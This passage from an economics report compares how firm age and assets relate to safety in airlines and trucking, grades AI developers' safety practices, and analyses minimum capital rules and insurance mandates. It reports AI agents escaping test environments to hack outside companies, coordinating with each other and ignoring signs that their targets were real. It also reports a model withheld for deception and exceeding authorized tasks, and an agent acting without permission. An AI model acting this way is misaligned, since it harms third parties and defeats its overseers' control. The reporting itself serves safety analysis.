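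Judged by fatal accidents, however, newcomers look less safe than established airlines. Barnett and Higgins (1989), in *Airline Safety*, found that the risk of death per flight in 1979–86 was twelve times as high on newcomers as on the established trunk airlines, which had long flown the main domestic routes. But only three of the 19 newcomers in their study had any passenger deaths, from one accident each. Oster and Zorn (1989) counted 0.90 fatal accidents per million flights at newcomers and 0.22 at established airlines.

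The results also depend on which airlines count as newcomers. World Airlines had more than 51 accidents per million flights in 1981–85, a rate based on only two accidents. Researchers counted it as new because it had only recently begun scheduled flights between states, though it had flown charters before deregulation. Oster (2012) considered the newcomers' effect on safety hard to assess from so few accidents, but not large.

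The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal programmes for Congress, later used a stricter definition. *Aviation Safety* (1996) counted an airline as new only for its first five years, and compared 79 new airlines with established ones from 1990 to 1994. The table gives rates per 100,000 flights. Commuter airlines fly smaller aircraft.

| | New, large aircraft | Established, large aircraft | New commuter | Established commuter |
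|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents | 1.35 | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| Incidents | 11.50 | 5.13 | 7.61 | 5.80 |

The alarming accident rate for new airlines with large aircraft is based on only four accidents, at three airlines. All the new airlines together had 13 accidents, compared with about eight expected at the established airlines' rate. Chance alone would produce an excess that large about one time in 18.

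Incidents are more common than accidents, so they give firmer evidence. New airlines had 52% more incidents per flight, although about half of these airlines had none. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airline safety, also took twice as many enforcement actions per flight against new airlines. However, it inspected new airlines with large aircraft about three times as often as established ones, so it had more chances to find violations. GAO did not adjust these rates for profit or debt, so weak finances may explain part of the gap.

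### New trucking companies and workplaces

Trucking has far more new companies and far more crashes than aviation. Corsi and Fanara (1988) found that new American trucking companies had more crashes and broke more safety rules than established ones, and called the improvement with experience a safety learning curve.

The Federal Highway Administration's *New Entrant Safety Research* (1999) looked for the same curve in about 23,500 safety reviews from 1993 to 1997. Companies one to three years old had 0.76 crashes per million miles, those five to six years old had 0.82, and those more than eight years old had 0.67. The oldest companies usually did best, but crash rates did not improve steadily with age. Rule-breaking did fall with each older age group. Violations of one set of safety-management rules dropped from 129 per thousand drivers in a company's first year to 33 over the next two years,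 and to 3 after eight years. New companies may have been breaking rules they had not yet learned, and some of those rules may have had little effect on crashes.

Later government analyses did find more crashes at new companies. Truckinginfo's *Study Shows Safety Learning Curve for New Carriers* reports that nearly half of the new companies had crash rates that regulators considered deficient, compared with less than a quarter of experienced companies. Part of that difference could come from size, because a company that drives 100,000 miles a year and has one crash has a rate of 10 per million miles, however careful it is.

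A more recent comparison deals with this problem. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which now regulates trucking companies, monitors each new company for 18 months and audits its safety. According to FreightWaves' *Crash data involving new truck, bus drivers getting worse*, FMCSA compared companies that had completed this programme within the past two years with randomly chosen established companies with similar fleets. The newer companies had twice as many crashes per vehicle and nearly twice as many fatal ones. This is the best evidence here that newer firms are more dangerous than established ones of the same size. However, the comparison doesn't adjust for finances or for how far each truck travels, and trucks that travel farther have more crashes.

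FreightWaves also reports that new companies' share of fatal truck and bus crashes rose from 4.6% in 2017 to 7.4% in 2022. The number of new companies grew too. New registrations averaged 8,500 a month in 2019 and 17,000 in 2021, according to its article *FMCSA data shows rise in crash rates among new-entrant carriers*, so the larger share of crashes does not show that new companies became more dangerous.

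*Is Occupational Injury Risk Higher at New Firms?* (Seabury, Mendeloff and Neuhauser, 2014) studied single-site Pennsylvania firms from 2001 to 2005 and found little correlation between a firm's age and its risk of injuries serious enough to cause a missed day of work. If anything, newer firms looked slightly safer. Among firms that had reported at least one injury in 2000, however, risk declined with age. Seabury and colleagues consider this consistent with new firms failing to report many of their injuries, since a firm that has reported one injury evidently knows how to do so. Alternatively, young firms that already have an injury on record may be unusually dangerous.

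Even size is hard to control for. RAND's *Are Small Businesses Riskier Than Larger Ones?* finds that among manufacturing sites with fewer than 20 workers, the most dangerous belonged to firms with 20 to 999 employees. A study that adjusts only for workplace size, or only for firm size, would miss this pattern.

### Survivors and beginners

Old firms can be safer on average than new ones even if no firm improves, as long as careless firms close at a higher rate. Suppose half of all new firms are careful, with a 1% chance of an accident each year, and half are careless, with a 5% chance. If 5% of the careful firms and 25% of the careless ones close each year, the average chance of an accident among firms still in business falls from 3% at the start to 1.9% after five years and 1.3% after ten. The same sorting makes an old borrower with a clean record a better risk in Diamond's model of lending.

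New airlines close often enough for survivorship to matter. GAO counted 90 that started flying between January 1990 and July 1995, and 33 of them had stopped by the end of that period. In its safety comparison, 20 new airlines moved into the established group when they reached their sixth year, so that group gained only newcomers that had lasted. Survivorship cannot easily explain the trucking result, because the newer companies in FMCSA's comparison had already passed a safety audit and still crashed twice as often.

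Inexperienced firms can also cause accidents without having decided to save money on safety. Oster and Zorn found that new airlines had 0.60 accidents initiated by pilot error per million flights, compared with 0.16 for the trunk airlines. The new airlines' pilots may have had less experience or training. The Safety Mag's *New small businesses often lack basic safety management, IWH study finds* (2026) reports similar concerns about new businesses in Ontario, many of which open without a safety management system and with staff who have not worked there long.

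FAA officials thought that some new airlines might have expanded their fleets faster than they could train staff and maintain aircraft. The timing of incidents gives this some support, since the incident rate at new airlines with large aircraft more than tripled between the first and second years. If inexperience or the gradual departure of bad firms fully explained the incidents, the rate should have been highest in the first year. But these airlines had only 34 incidents in five years, so the pattern could easily be due to chance.

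Training seems to help small new trucking companies. Those that FMCSA trained and tested had fewer crashes and violations and were more likely to stay in business. This suggests that part of the problem was a lack of knowledge, since training does not give a company more assets to lose. But the companies that took part may have been more careful from the start.

### How to separate the explanations

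A study could separate learning from selection by following every firm from its first day, including those that later closed, and comparing each with its own earlier record. If accidents become rarer within individual firms, the firms themselves have changed, whereas a decline only in the average across firms means that the dangerous firms have left.

Rose's same-airline comparisons come close to this. They show no effect of experience on accidents overall, but an additional 2.5 billion miles of flying was associated with 63% fewer incident reports at the same airline. More experienced airlines also had fewer fatal accidents, but Rose did not make the same-airline comparison for those, so selection might explain the difference.

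Rose measured an airline's experience in miles flown. Age in years would have worked less well because every airline gets one year older each year, so a model that already adjusts for the airline and the calendar year cannot isolate the steady effect of ageing. Miles avoid this problem because they build up at different speeds, but they build up fastest at big airlines, so they partly measure size.

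A firm that has fewer accidents as it ages may have learned more, or it may have more to lose. Separating these explanations would take two experiments. In one, researchers would offer free training to a random half of new firms, which would change what the firms know but not what they stand to lose. In the other, a government would phase in a bond requirement, as Texas did, and researchers would compare young and old firms with the same assets. If the young firms responded more strongly, youth itself would seem to weaken a firm's incentive to be careful. Researchers could also measure precautions such as maintenance and training directly, instead of waiting for accidents.

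### What the evidence says about age

The direct evidence on age is limited and mixed, and none of it shows that firms choose to take less care because they are young. FMCSA's comparison holds fleet size constant but not finances. Rose adjusts for profit and, in some estimates, size, but measures miles flown rather than years in business. The evidence that firms cut safety when they are short of money is stronger, despite the disagreement over debt. Boomhower's small drillers illustrate that a firm can still be poor and careless after many years in business.

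Inexperience therefore remains a reason for concern about young AI developers, and it has little to do with incentives. Requiring a new developer to hold more capital would not teach its staff how agents fail, but training or outside inspection might. An older company releasing its first agents would also be inexperienced, much like World Airlines, which knew how to fly charters but was new to scheduled service.

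## What AI developers of different ages and means do about safety

Researchers could compare thousands of trucking companies and more than a hundred airlines, but only about a dozen companies build AI models near the frontier. Even so, outsiders can see roughly how much each company could pay, what it publishes about its precautions, and how it behaves when a precaution would delay it or cost it money.

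### Who could pay a $20 billion bill

Trout set the threshold of his solvency test at $20 billion because the largest liability policies, for airlines and nuclear plants, pay out a few billion dollars each, and he believed no company had more than $20 billion of cover in total. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon passed easily, each with net assets of hundreds of billions of dollars in 2025.

Mistral, a French developer founded in 2023, had revenue of about $30 million a year. Investors valued it at about $6 billion, but victims could not have collected anything close to that, because most of a start-up's value lies in its algorithms, brand and staff. California does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a rival, so the staff of a failing developer there could leave at once.

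Anthropic was a borderline case when its revenue was about $2 billion, and its ability to pay depended on its investors. It is now well above the threshold. A $20 billion bill would take less than a sixth of the $131 billion that Mowshowitz counted after its October 2026 securities filing. But if Anthropic failed, its suppliers of computing power would have claims alongside those of any victims.

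OpenAI has grown a great deal, but it still depends on investors to be able to pay for an accident. The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) reports that OpenAI took in about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. A $20 billion liability bill would equal about five and a half months of such losses. If an accident scared off investors, OpenAI could run short of money even without the bill.

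At the end of 2024, xAI's annualized revenue was only about $100 million, but Trout thought it much less likely to be judgment-proof than the other start-ups, partly because Elon Musk backed it. SpaceX now owns xAI and could afford to pay $20 billion in damages, but it might not have to if xAI is still a separate company.

Even Mistral's entire value would not cover the bill unless it had more than tripled since 2025. It is harder to tell what the Chinese start-ups could pay. For DeepSeek, that depends partly on whether the hedge fund that founded it would help. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, relies on Nvidia chips in overseas data centres. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses access to those chips entirely.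 Moonshot only rents the chips, so victims could not seize them, and losing access to them is a more immediate worry for its owners than a rare accident.

By late 2026, the young developers least likely to be able to pay $20 billion were followers, while the young leaders had become rich or at least well funded. But even the leaders could not pay for a large enough accident. This is one reason why Friedman, in *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, thinks that frontier developers in general underinvest in safety. If he is right, comparing developers with one another will miss much of the problem, because even the most careful may be doing too little.

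### How the developers' grades compare

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine developers on 37 indicators, from tests for dangerous abilities to whistleblower protection. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence up to 3 June 2026, mostly from public sources, and sent each company a survey.

Seven outside experts then gave the companies letter grades in six areas, though not every expert graded every area. They judged the companies against fixed standards rather than ranking them, and each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. The overall score is the average of the six areas on the US grade-point scale, where an A is worth 4 and an F is worth 0.

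The table sets the results beside three features that might explain them. "Leaders" are the three companies with the strongest public models in 2026.

| Developer | Dates from | Means | Place in the race | Grade | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2021 | Rich | Leader | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2015 | Large revenue, larger costs | Leader | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1998 (Google) | Rich | Leader | C | 2.01 |
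| Meta | 2004 | Rich | Follower | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | 2019 | Start-up | Follower | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 2009 | Rich parent | Follower | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | 2023 | Rich parent | Follower | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | 2023 | Start-up | Follower | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | 2023 | Start-up | Follower | F | 0.33 |

Developers' safety grades correspond most closely to their positions in the AI race. The three leaders have the top three grades, and the lowest of these is well above the highest grade among the developers behind them.

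Safety scores track a developer's age less closely. Developers founded before 2010 average 1.40, those founded from 2015 to 2021 average 1.94, and the three founded in 2023 average 0.48. The bottom of the table fits the concern about young firms, but the leaders rank in order from youngest to oldest.

Wealthier developers also tend to get higher grades. The six developers with large resources average 1.63, and the three start-ups average 0.56. However, Z.ai, a Chinese start-up, scores almost the same as Alibaba Cloud, which is ten years older and belongs to one of China's largest companies. xAI also has a rich parent, but its score is much closer to DeepSeek's than to Meta's.

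Nine companies are too few to separate these explanations. If grades were unrelated to rank, the three leaders would still take the top three places about once in 84 times. The three newest companies would take the bottom three places just as often if age made no difference. These three are also followers, so their grades could reflect their youth, their rank or both.

The grades also depend on how much a company discloses, so a very careful developer that disclosed little would get a poor grade. Five of the nine companies answered the Future of Life Institute's survey, and those five hold the top five places. The institute cannot check what companies tell it, and it cannot assess some important precautions, such as spending on security to prevent model theft.

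A follower may also have less to guard against. A company whose model cannot find flaws in other people's software has little need for elaborate tests of that ability, yet the experts grade every company by the same standards. This might excuse some of the low grades, but only briefly. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) puts the best downloadable model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, only about three months behind the best closed ones.

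Current harms, one of the six areas, is the closest to what products do and depends less on company documents than the others. It covers how models perform on safety tests, what harm they have reportedly done and how companies handle military uses. Meta, a rich company more than twenty years old, gets a D- in this area, while Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai, a start-up from 2019, both get a C-.

### What developers put in writing

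*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety frameworks of twelve developers. In these written policies, a company explains how it will look for catastrophic risks, how much risk it will accept and what it will do if a model becomes too dangerous. The researchers checked each framework against 65 criteria, which they adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave a firm commitment a higher score than a phrase like "may consider".

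Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Microsoft and Amazon, which are much older, each scored 18%. Nvidia, founded in 1993, scored 16%, the same as xAI. Cohere, a Canadian start-up, scored lowest at 8%. The six developers founded before 2005 average 17% and the six newer ones average 21%, so on this evidence being newer looks like a slight advantage.

That comparison leaves out developers that published no framework, including six that had promised one at a 2024 summit in Seoul: Mistral, Zhipu (now Z.ai), MiniMax, 01.AI, Inflection and Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute. All six were founded in 2019 or later. If each counts as zero, the average for the newer developers falls to 10.5%, compared with 17% for the older ones.

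Young developers therefore range from having the strongest framework to having none, while the older developers that published one scored between 10% and 21%. The Future of Life Institute's scores also vary most among the newer companies. Being young seems to make a developer's safety policy harder to predict, but not reliably worse.

Expense alone does not explain the low scores. Stelling and colleagues calculate that a developer could score 51% by adopting, on each point, the best provision that any of the twelve had already written. The gap between typical and best practice was widest for governance, which includes who can stop a release and who audits the decision. Only Anthropic described anything like an executive responsible for risk. Appointing one costs a company little money but can limit the chief executive's freedom to act quickly.

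Developers may also fail to keep their written commitments. xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document in which a developer reports its test results, although it had promised in its framework to share them. A draft of that framework set specific limits on dangerous abilities. Grok 4 exceeded those limits in tests of hacking ability, and the final version, released in August 2025, no longer included them. Scores for written policies would miss such conduct, though the policies themselves make it easier to detect.

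*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen companies on how much they reveal about their models and their business. Many of its 100 items concern training data, energy use or customers rather than safety. IBM, which is more than a century old, scored 95. Writer and AI21 Labs, two young companies that sell mainly to businesses, came next. Mistral, Midjourney and xAI were last, with an average of 15.

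Neither a company's age nor its rank in the AI race explains that order, since Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta all finished in the middle, along with DeepSeek and Alibaba. The type of customer fits better, because the four companies that sell mainly to businesses were considerably more open than the rest. Reputation theory would predict this if business customers ask more questions before they buy. The effort companies put into preparing their own reports also mattered, and all four of these companies prepared one.

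Wan and colleagues also scored six of the companies in both earlier editions, so the companies' scores can be compared as they aged. From 2023 to 2025, Meta fell from first among the six to last, and OpenAI fell from second to second last. AI21 Labs' score rose from 25 to 66. More than half of the questions were new in 2025, which may explain some of these changes, but there is no sign that developers generally become more transparent as they get older and richer.

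### Followers that give their models away

DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Z.ai and Mistral still had not published a safety framework when the Future of Life Institute reported in July 2026. Moonshot was not among the nine companies in the institute's index or the twelve whose frameworks Stelling and colleagues scored.

These companies release many of their models with open weights, so anyone can download and run them. The developer cannot recall such a model after discovering a fault or stop users from removing its safeguards. Precautions before release therefore matter more than they do for a model that stays on the developer's computers. Harm is also harder to trace back to the developer when other people run the model on their own machines, so liability may put less pressure on the developer.

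A developer without a framework may still take precautions. The institute's reviewers credited Z.ai with some safety research and a system for responding to incidents. They also praised Alibaba for reporting its models' tendency to act against their developer's intentions, and thought the company responded properly when one of its AI agents acted without permission.

The Future of Life Institute attributes the Chinese developers' ratings largely to Chinese regulation, so ratings may not show what a company would do voluntarily. But Mistral came last despite being based in the European Union, which has some of the world's most extensive AI rules.

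Testing the models directly would avoid some of the problems with company documents. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index of how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. The testers run open-weight models without the separate filters a company might add, because a malicious user could do the same. The index's first version concentrates on harms that almost everyone condemns. It does not yet cover malicious tool calls, in which an agent uses software to do something harmful, so a model could score well and still be dangerous as an agent.

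### Promises that depend on rivals

If competition makes developers careless, they are likely to cut precautions that slow them down. Trout cites press reports that leading firms rushed their tests for dangerous abilities or ran them only after releasing their models. He also notes that OpenAI disbanded its team working on how to control AI systems more capable than people.

Trout also cites a survey in which 70% of machine-learning experts wanted safety research to have a higher priority. When the survey's examples of safety research included everyday problems such as biased decisions, about the same share wanted "more" or "much more" priority, but fewer chose "much more". Trout takes this to mean that developers particularly neglect catastrophic risks. That is a lot to infer from the wording of a question, and experts' views on research priorities don't show how much care any company takes.

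The timing of outside tests is still a problem. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testing was complete only after a period of broad use inside the company. None of the other companies disclosed when its outside tests took place relative to internal use, so OpenAI's answer makes it look worse than competitors that may do the same or less.

The clearest sign of competitive pressure is in the developers' own policies. Anthropic had promised to pause on its own if its models became too dangerous to develop safely. Its revised policy of February 2026 promised only to consider a pause, depending on what competitors were doing. OpenAI's policy also allows it to adjust its requirements in response to competitors. Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened their pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interprets the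 institute's findings as a sign that the voluntary system has begun to weaken before governments have built a lasting replacement.

These four companies were founded between 1998 and 2021, and none of them is poor, so a lack of assets probably doesn't explain why all four changed their promises in the same direction. Some of them cite pressure from rivals. That they rewrote the promises at all suggests they expected the original versions to constrain them, since they would otherwise have had little reason to change them. But they may never have intended to keep the original promises, in which case the new versions are only more candid.

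Anthropic and OpenAI have both said they support having the option to slow or pause frontier development. Their condition is that well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stop at the same time and on terms that everyone can verify. This fits Friedman's view that no firm wants to be careful alone.

### Precautions that cost something

Developers sometimes accept a delay for safety reasons. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reports that OpenAI dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, the model showed more deception and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorized to do.

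OpenAI was losing more than $3 billion a month and had close rivals when it decided not to release a model because of internal tests. A simple theory in which companies race to survive would have predicted a release. The decision shows that such tests could stop a release at a company under heavy pressure.

OpenAI's decision not to release the model is weaker evidence that the company guards against rare disasters. Business customers do not want an agent that deceives them or exceeds its instructions, so releasing the model could have reduced OpenAI's sales. The company was also already facing criticism over its agents' conduct, and it did not have to wait long for a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November.

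Anthropic has turned down revenue too. In April 2026 it held back its Mythos model from general release because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in software. Hackers would have used it mostly against people who were not Anthropic's customers, so customers' own safety does not fully explain the restriction. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic also gave up a Pentagon contract rather than allow unrestricted use of its model, because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance.

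Such decisions are better evidence of care than a published policy, because a company that cared only about appearances would avoid the expensive ones. They are also easier for a leading company to make. Customers who want the best model may wait a month for it, but a trailing company that delays its model by a month may find that nobody wants it any more. This could help explain why companies' grades match their rank more closely than their age.

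### Break-ins by old and young developers' models

In the summer of 2026, precautions failed at several of the best-graded developers. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #79* that agents at OpenAI and Anthropic got onto the internet from supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July after communicating and working together.

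Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four break-ins during tests of its models' hacking skills. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a wrong setting had connected them to the real internet. The models discounted signs that their targets were real and carried on.

Older companies' AI models have also hacked other companies. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) reports one case, and The Indian Express' *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) reports others. The four developers are between about five and 28 years old, and at least three could easily pay for damage on this scale.

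Neither youth nor lack of money can explain break-ins at all four. Making sure a test machine is offline costs very little compared with training a model, so a shortage of money is not a convincing reason for failing to do it. Haste may have contributed, and so may inexperience, which affects old companies as well as young ones when the activity is new. Google had run computer systems for more than two decades, but nobody had long experience of testing agents that could break into companies on their own.

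The number of break-ins alone cannot show which developer is the most careful, because it also depends on how many such tests each company ran and how capable its agents were. As with the airlines, companies that look for incidents and report them appear worse than companies that do not. By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). A follower that has published none may have safer agents or less capable ones, or it may not be checking for misbehaviour.

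The victims were third parties, and the developer was using some of the agents internally when they did the damage. Customers could not have protected these victims by choosing a safer product. Outside testing before a public release would not have helped either if the company was already using the model widely.

### What the founders believe

Developers may also differ because their leaders have different beliefs about the danger. Stanford HAI, the university institute that publicizes the transparency index, concludes in *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* that a company's openness depends mainly on how much the company chooses to prioritize it, rather than on industry-wide incentives.

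Anthropic and Mistral, founded only two years apart, fit this explanation. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI intending to make safety central to their new company, while Mistral's leaders, according to the Future of Life Institute, consistently play down the risks of frontier AI. The two companies are at opposite ends of the institute's table. They also differ in wealth and rank, but Anthropic prioritized safety in its public statements before it was rich or ahead.

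Musk does not fit so easily. He compared AI to "summoning the demon" as early as 2014, yet his company has a failing grade. Trout suggests why fear of AI might not make a developer careful. Many industry leaders seem to believe that whoever wins the race will decide humanity's future. A founder who believes that and distrusts competitors could see moving fast as the responsible choice.

Leaders' beliefs also don't easily explain changes over time. Dario Amodei ran Anthropic, and Sam Altman ran OpenAI, both before and after the companies made their safety promises depend on what competitors do. Either man may have changed his mind, but growing competition is a simpler explanation.

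A developer that suddenly became richer while the same person stayed in charge would help separate the effect of beliefs from that of resources. The closest case is xAI, which gained more money when SpaceX bought it in February 2026, with Musk running both companies. Its grade still fell from a D in the previous winter's index to an F in the summer. Part of the fall may reflect xAI's failure to answer the survey, and a few months may be too short for new money to change how a company tests its models.

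## Minimum capital and compulsory insurance compared

A government can deal with firms that have too little to lose by requiring every firm in a dangerous activity to hold a minimum amount of assets (a minimum capital rule) or liability insurance (an insurance mandate). Most of the statutes that Shavell examined for his 2005 paper combine the two, letting a firm with too few assets make up the difference with insurance.

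A capital rule mainly affects which firms take part in the activity. Insurance also makes them more or less careful, depending on what the insurer can observe.

### Which firms a capital rule keeps out

In Shavell's model, each firm's assets are fixed, so a capital rule only determines which firms may operate. It helps by excluding the poorest firms, which would have taken the least care and started the most projects that were not worth their full cost. It doesn't make the admitted firms more careful, because they have as much to lose as before.

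Take the earlier example of an accident that does $10 billion of damage. The firm with $400 million in assets spends $1 million on care and has a 0.5% chance of an accident. If the government requires $2.5 billion in assets, that firm must stay out of the market. A firm that just meets the requirement spends $4 million on care and has a 0.2% chance of an accident, but it would spend the same amount and have the same risk without the rule.

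Excluding the poorer firm can also make society worse off. The firm's activity costs society 51 in total, so the rule prevents a net loss of 21 if the project is worth 30 but gives up a net gain of 9 if it is worth 60.

The best requirement therefore depends on how valuable the projects are. Suppose their values are spread evenly between 0 and 39, for rich and poor firms alike. A firm with assets of 2,500 will start any project worth more than 9, its own expected cost. Those projects are worth 24 on average, which equals their cost to society. On average, poorer firms' projects would be worth less than they cost society and richer firms' projects would be worth more, so the best requirement is 2,500. If projects can be worth up to 79, the best requirement falls to 625, and if they can be worth 200 or more, it is zero.

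Shavell proves that, in general, a capital rule does some good only if the average project is worth less than the expected harm from a firm that takes no care, which is 100 here. Two people who agree about how dangerous AI is could therefore disagree about a capital rule because one expects much larger benefits from AI.

Shavell also proves that the best minimum capital requirement is less than the full harm. Suppose the government lowers it from $10 billion to $9.9 billion. A firm with $9.9 billion takes almost the right care, and any project it wrongly starts costs society at most about $100,000. But if the firm has a project worth $30 million, letting it operate gains society $11 million.

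Evidence from the American insurance industry fits the prediction that a capital requirement changes which firms take part but not how they behave. Munch and Smallwood, in *Solvency regulation in the property-liability insurance industry*, compared states' capital requirements for insurers using data from 1958 to 1975. States with higher requirements had fewer insolvencies, but only because they had fewer small, risky insurers. Three tests found no sign that the requirements made the remaining insurers less likely to fail. At the average requirement of $735,000, a state had about 84 fewer home-based insurers than it otherwise would have had, a large effect given that the average state had 117. The states also differed in other ways, and the study measured insolvencies rather than accidents.

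Munch and Smallwood expected capital rules to fall mostly on small, new firms. A new insurer has few customers and little reputation to protect, so it would normally choose to hold less capital than an old one. It also pays more for capital until its managers have shown investors that they are competent and honest. A capital rule can therefore shut out young firms even if it applies equally to firms of every age.

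### When owners can put in more money

A firm that falls short of the capital requirement may be able to raise money instead of closing. In Pitchford's *How Liable Should a Lender Be?* (1995), as Shavell describes it, the only benefit of a capital rule is that owners invest more in their firms, so the firms have more to lose and take more care. The best requirement in that model is the most the owners can invest.

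If the owners of the firm with 400 put in another 2,100, it will spend 4 on care instead of 1, and the total cost to everyone will fall by 27, from 51 to 24. But investors usually want a higher return than a company earns on money it keeps in reserve. If the difference comes to more than about 1.3% of the added 2,100 over the life of the project, keeping the money in reserve costs more than the 27 it saves.

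The capital also has to stay in the firm. If owners can withdraw it after getting a licence, or pledge it to lenders who are paid before victims, they can meet the requirement without having more to lose.

### What the insurer can see

Suppose the firm with 400 must instead buy insurance that pays the full 10,000. If the insurer can observe the firm's care, a fair premium (one equal to the expected claims) is 100 when the firm spends nothing on care, 50 when it spends 1 and 10 when it spends 9. The firm will spend 9 on care and 10 on the premium, for a total of 19. A firm rich enough to pay for the accident itself would also spend 9 on care.

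If the insurer cannot observe care, it has to charge a flat premium. Being careful then doesn't lower the firm's premium, and the firm loses nothing in an accident, so it spends nothing on care. Its chance of an accident rises to 1%, double what it was without insurance, and the fair premium is 100.

Shavell's version of the mandate avoids most of this problem because the firm's own assets count towards the requirement and it insures only the rest, so an accident would still take everything it has. At a flat price, the firm would pay a premium of about 52 and have 348 to lose instead of 400, and its spending on care would fall only from 1 to 0.87. Shavell calls this effect premium-related moral hazard.

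| Rule | Spending on care | Chance of an accident | Firm's own total cost | Total cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule, assets of 400 | 1 | 0.5% | 3 | 51 |
| Full insurance, priced on observed care | 9 | 0.1% | 19 | 19 |
| Full insurance, flat price | 0 | 1% | 100 | 100 |
| Insurance on top of the firm's 400, flat price | 0.87 | 0.54% | 54 | 54 |
| Capital rule, firm with exactly 2,500 | 4 | 0.2% | 9 | 24 |

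The last two columns are equal wherever the firm has insurance for the full harm. Even a flat premium makes the firm pay for the danger it creates, so it starts only projects that are worth their full cost. A capital rule doesn't do this, so the firm with 2,500 in capital starts any project worth more than 9, though each costs society 24.

Another of Shavell's examples shows why this can matter more than care. An activity has a 10% chance of causing harm of 100 however careful people are, so the expected harm is 10. Two thirds of the people who might take up the activity would gain 5 from it and one third would gain 15, so only the second group should do it. Requiring assets of at least 50 deters the people who would gain 5, but it also bars those who would gain 15 and have less than 50. Compulsory insurance costs 10, so it also deters the first group, but it lets in anyone in the second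 group who can pay the premium.

Shavell proves that when insurers can observe care, the best insurance mandate is always better than the best capital rule. When they can't, either may be better. In Shavell's example of a capital rule doing better, care costs a firm 2.49 and saves it 2.50, a margin so thin that a premium of just over 0.2 is enough to make the firm careless. For rare disasters, a fair premium is usually small compared with a substantial firm's assets, so it weakens the incentive to be careful only slightly. A flat premium may do little damage if the firm's own money is lost first, but insurance that pays from the first dollar is much more dangerous.

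These results assume fair premiums, which AI developers are unlikely to get soon. After talking to insurers, Trout expects a few hundred million dollars of cover for catastrophic AI risks to cost about 6–10% of the amount insured, and thinks cover much above $500 million might not be available at all. Insurance against cyberattacks typically costs 0.05–0.5%. At 6%, full insurance in the example would cost 600, more than the firm with 400 owns. The mandate would then exclude that firm, as the capital rule does, no matter how careful the firm was.

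Shavell notes that a firm, unlike a driver, can borrow against its expected profits to pay a premium. Borrowing helps a firm with a good project if the premium is fair, but it doesn't help much if the insurer charges six times the expected loss or if lenders can't tell a good AI project from a bad one.

### Requirements that protect customers

Shavell (2002), in *Minimum Asset Requirements*, argues that capital rules are worth having only when a firm's victims are strangers rather than customers. Customers who know that a firm is too poor to compensate them will pay less for its product, so the firm already loses money by being poor.

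The product in the earlier example costs 10 to make without care and 12 with it, and care reduces expected harm from 9 to 3. Suppose a firm can afford to pay for only a third of any harm. Its customers bear expected losses of 6 without care and 2 with it. They will pay 4 more for the careful version, so even this firm has reason to spend the extra 2.

If customers can't observe how careful a firm is but know how rich it is, a poor firm will take too little care. Shavell finds that a minimum capital rule still does more harm than good, because customers can work out that a poor firm is likely to be careless. They will buy from it only if the product is worth the risk, and banning the firm would stop sales that benefit both sides.

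This works even if the law doesn't require firms to disclose their assets. The richest firm that hasn't disclosed can charge more by publishing certified accounts, and once it does, the next richest has the same reason to publish. Eventually customers assume that any firm that still hasn't published has no assets.

The argument fails if firms cannot prove what they own. In one of Shavell's examples, two firms with no assets sell a product with expected harm of 50, while two richer firms spend 15 to make a safe one. Customers value the product at 20. If they can't tell the firms apart, they expect a loss of 25 and buy from none of them, so a capital rule that removed the poor firms would allow the safe firms to sell. Shavell replies that a government able to enforce such a rule must know each firm's assets, and could publish them instead.

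Customers of an AI company, though, would have to work out how likely a new model is to harm them as well as read the company's accounts. Shavell assumes that customers get this right on average, so the conclusion is less certain for chatbots that give medical advice than for products with a long accident record. It still suggests that a requirement for AI developers should be based on the harm they could do to strangers, such as the owners of computers that an agent breaks into.

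Governments often impose capital rules where the victims are customers, as with home builders. Shavell thinks their main purpose is to make sure victims get paid, and doubts this is a good use of the rules because lawsuits are expensive. One American study found that victims received only 42% of what defendants paid.

### When care limits the damage

Shavell's reasons for setting the requirement below the full harm depend on care making accidents less likely. Kim and Koh (2019), in *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, analyze the case where care instead makes accidents less severe.

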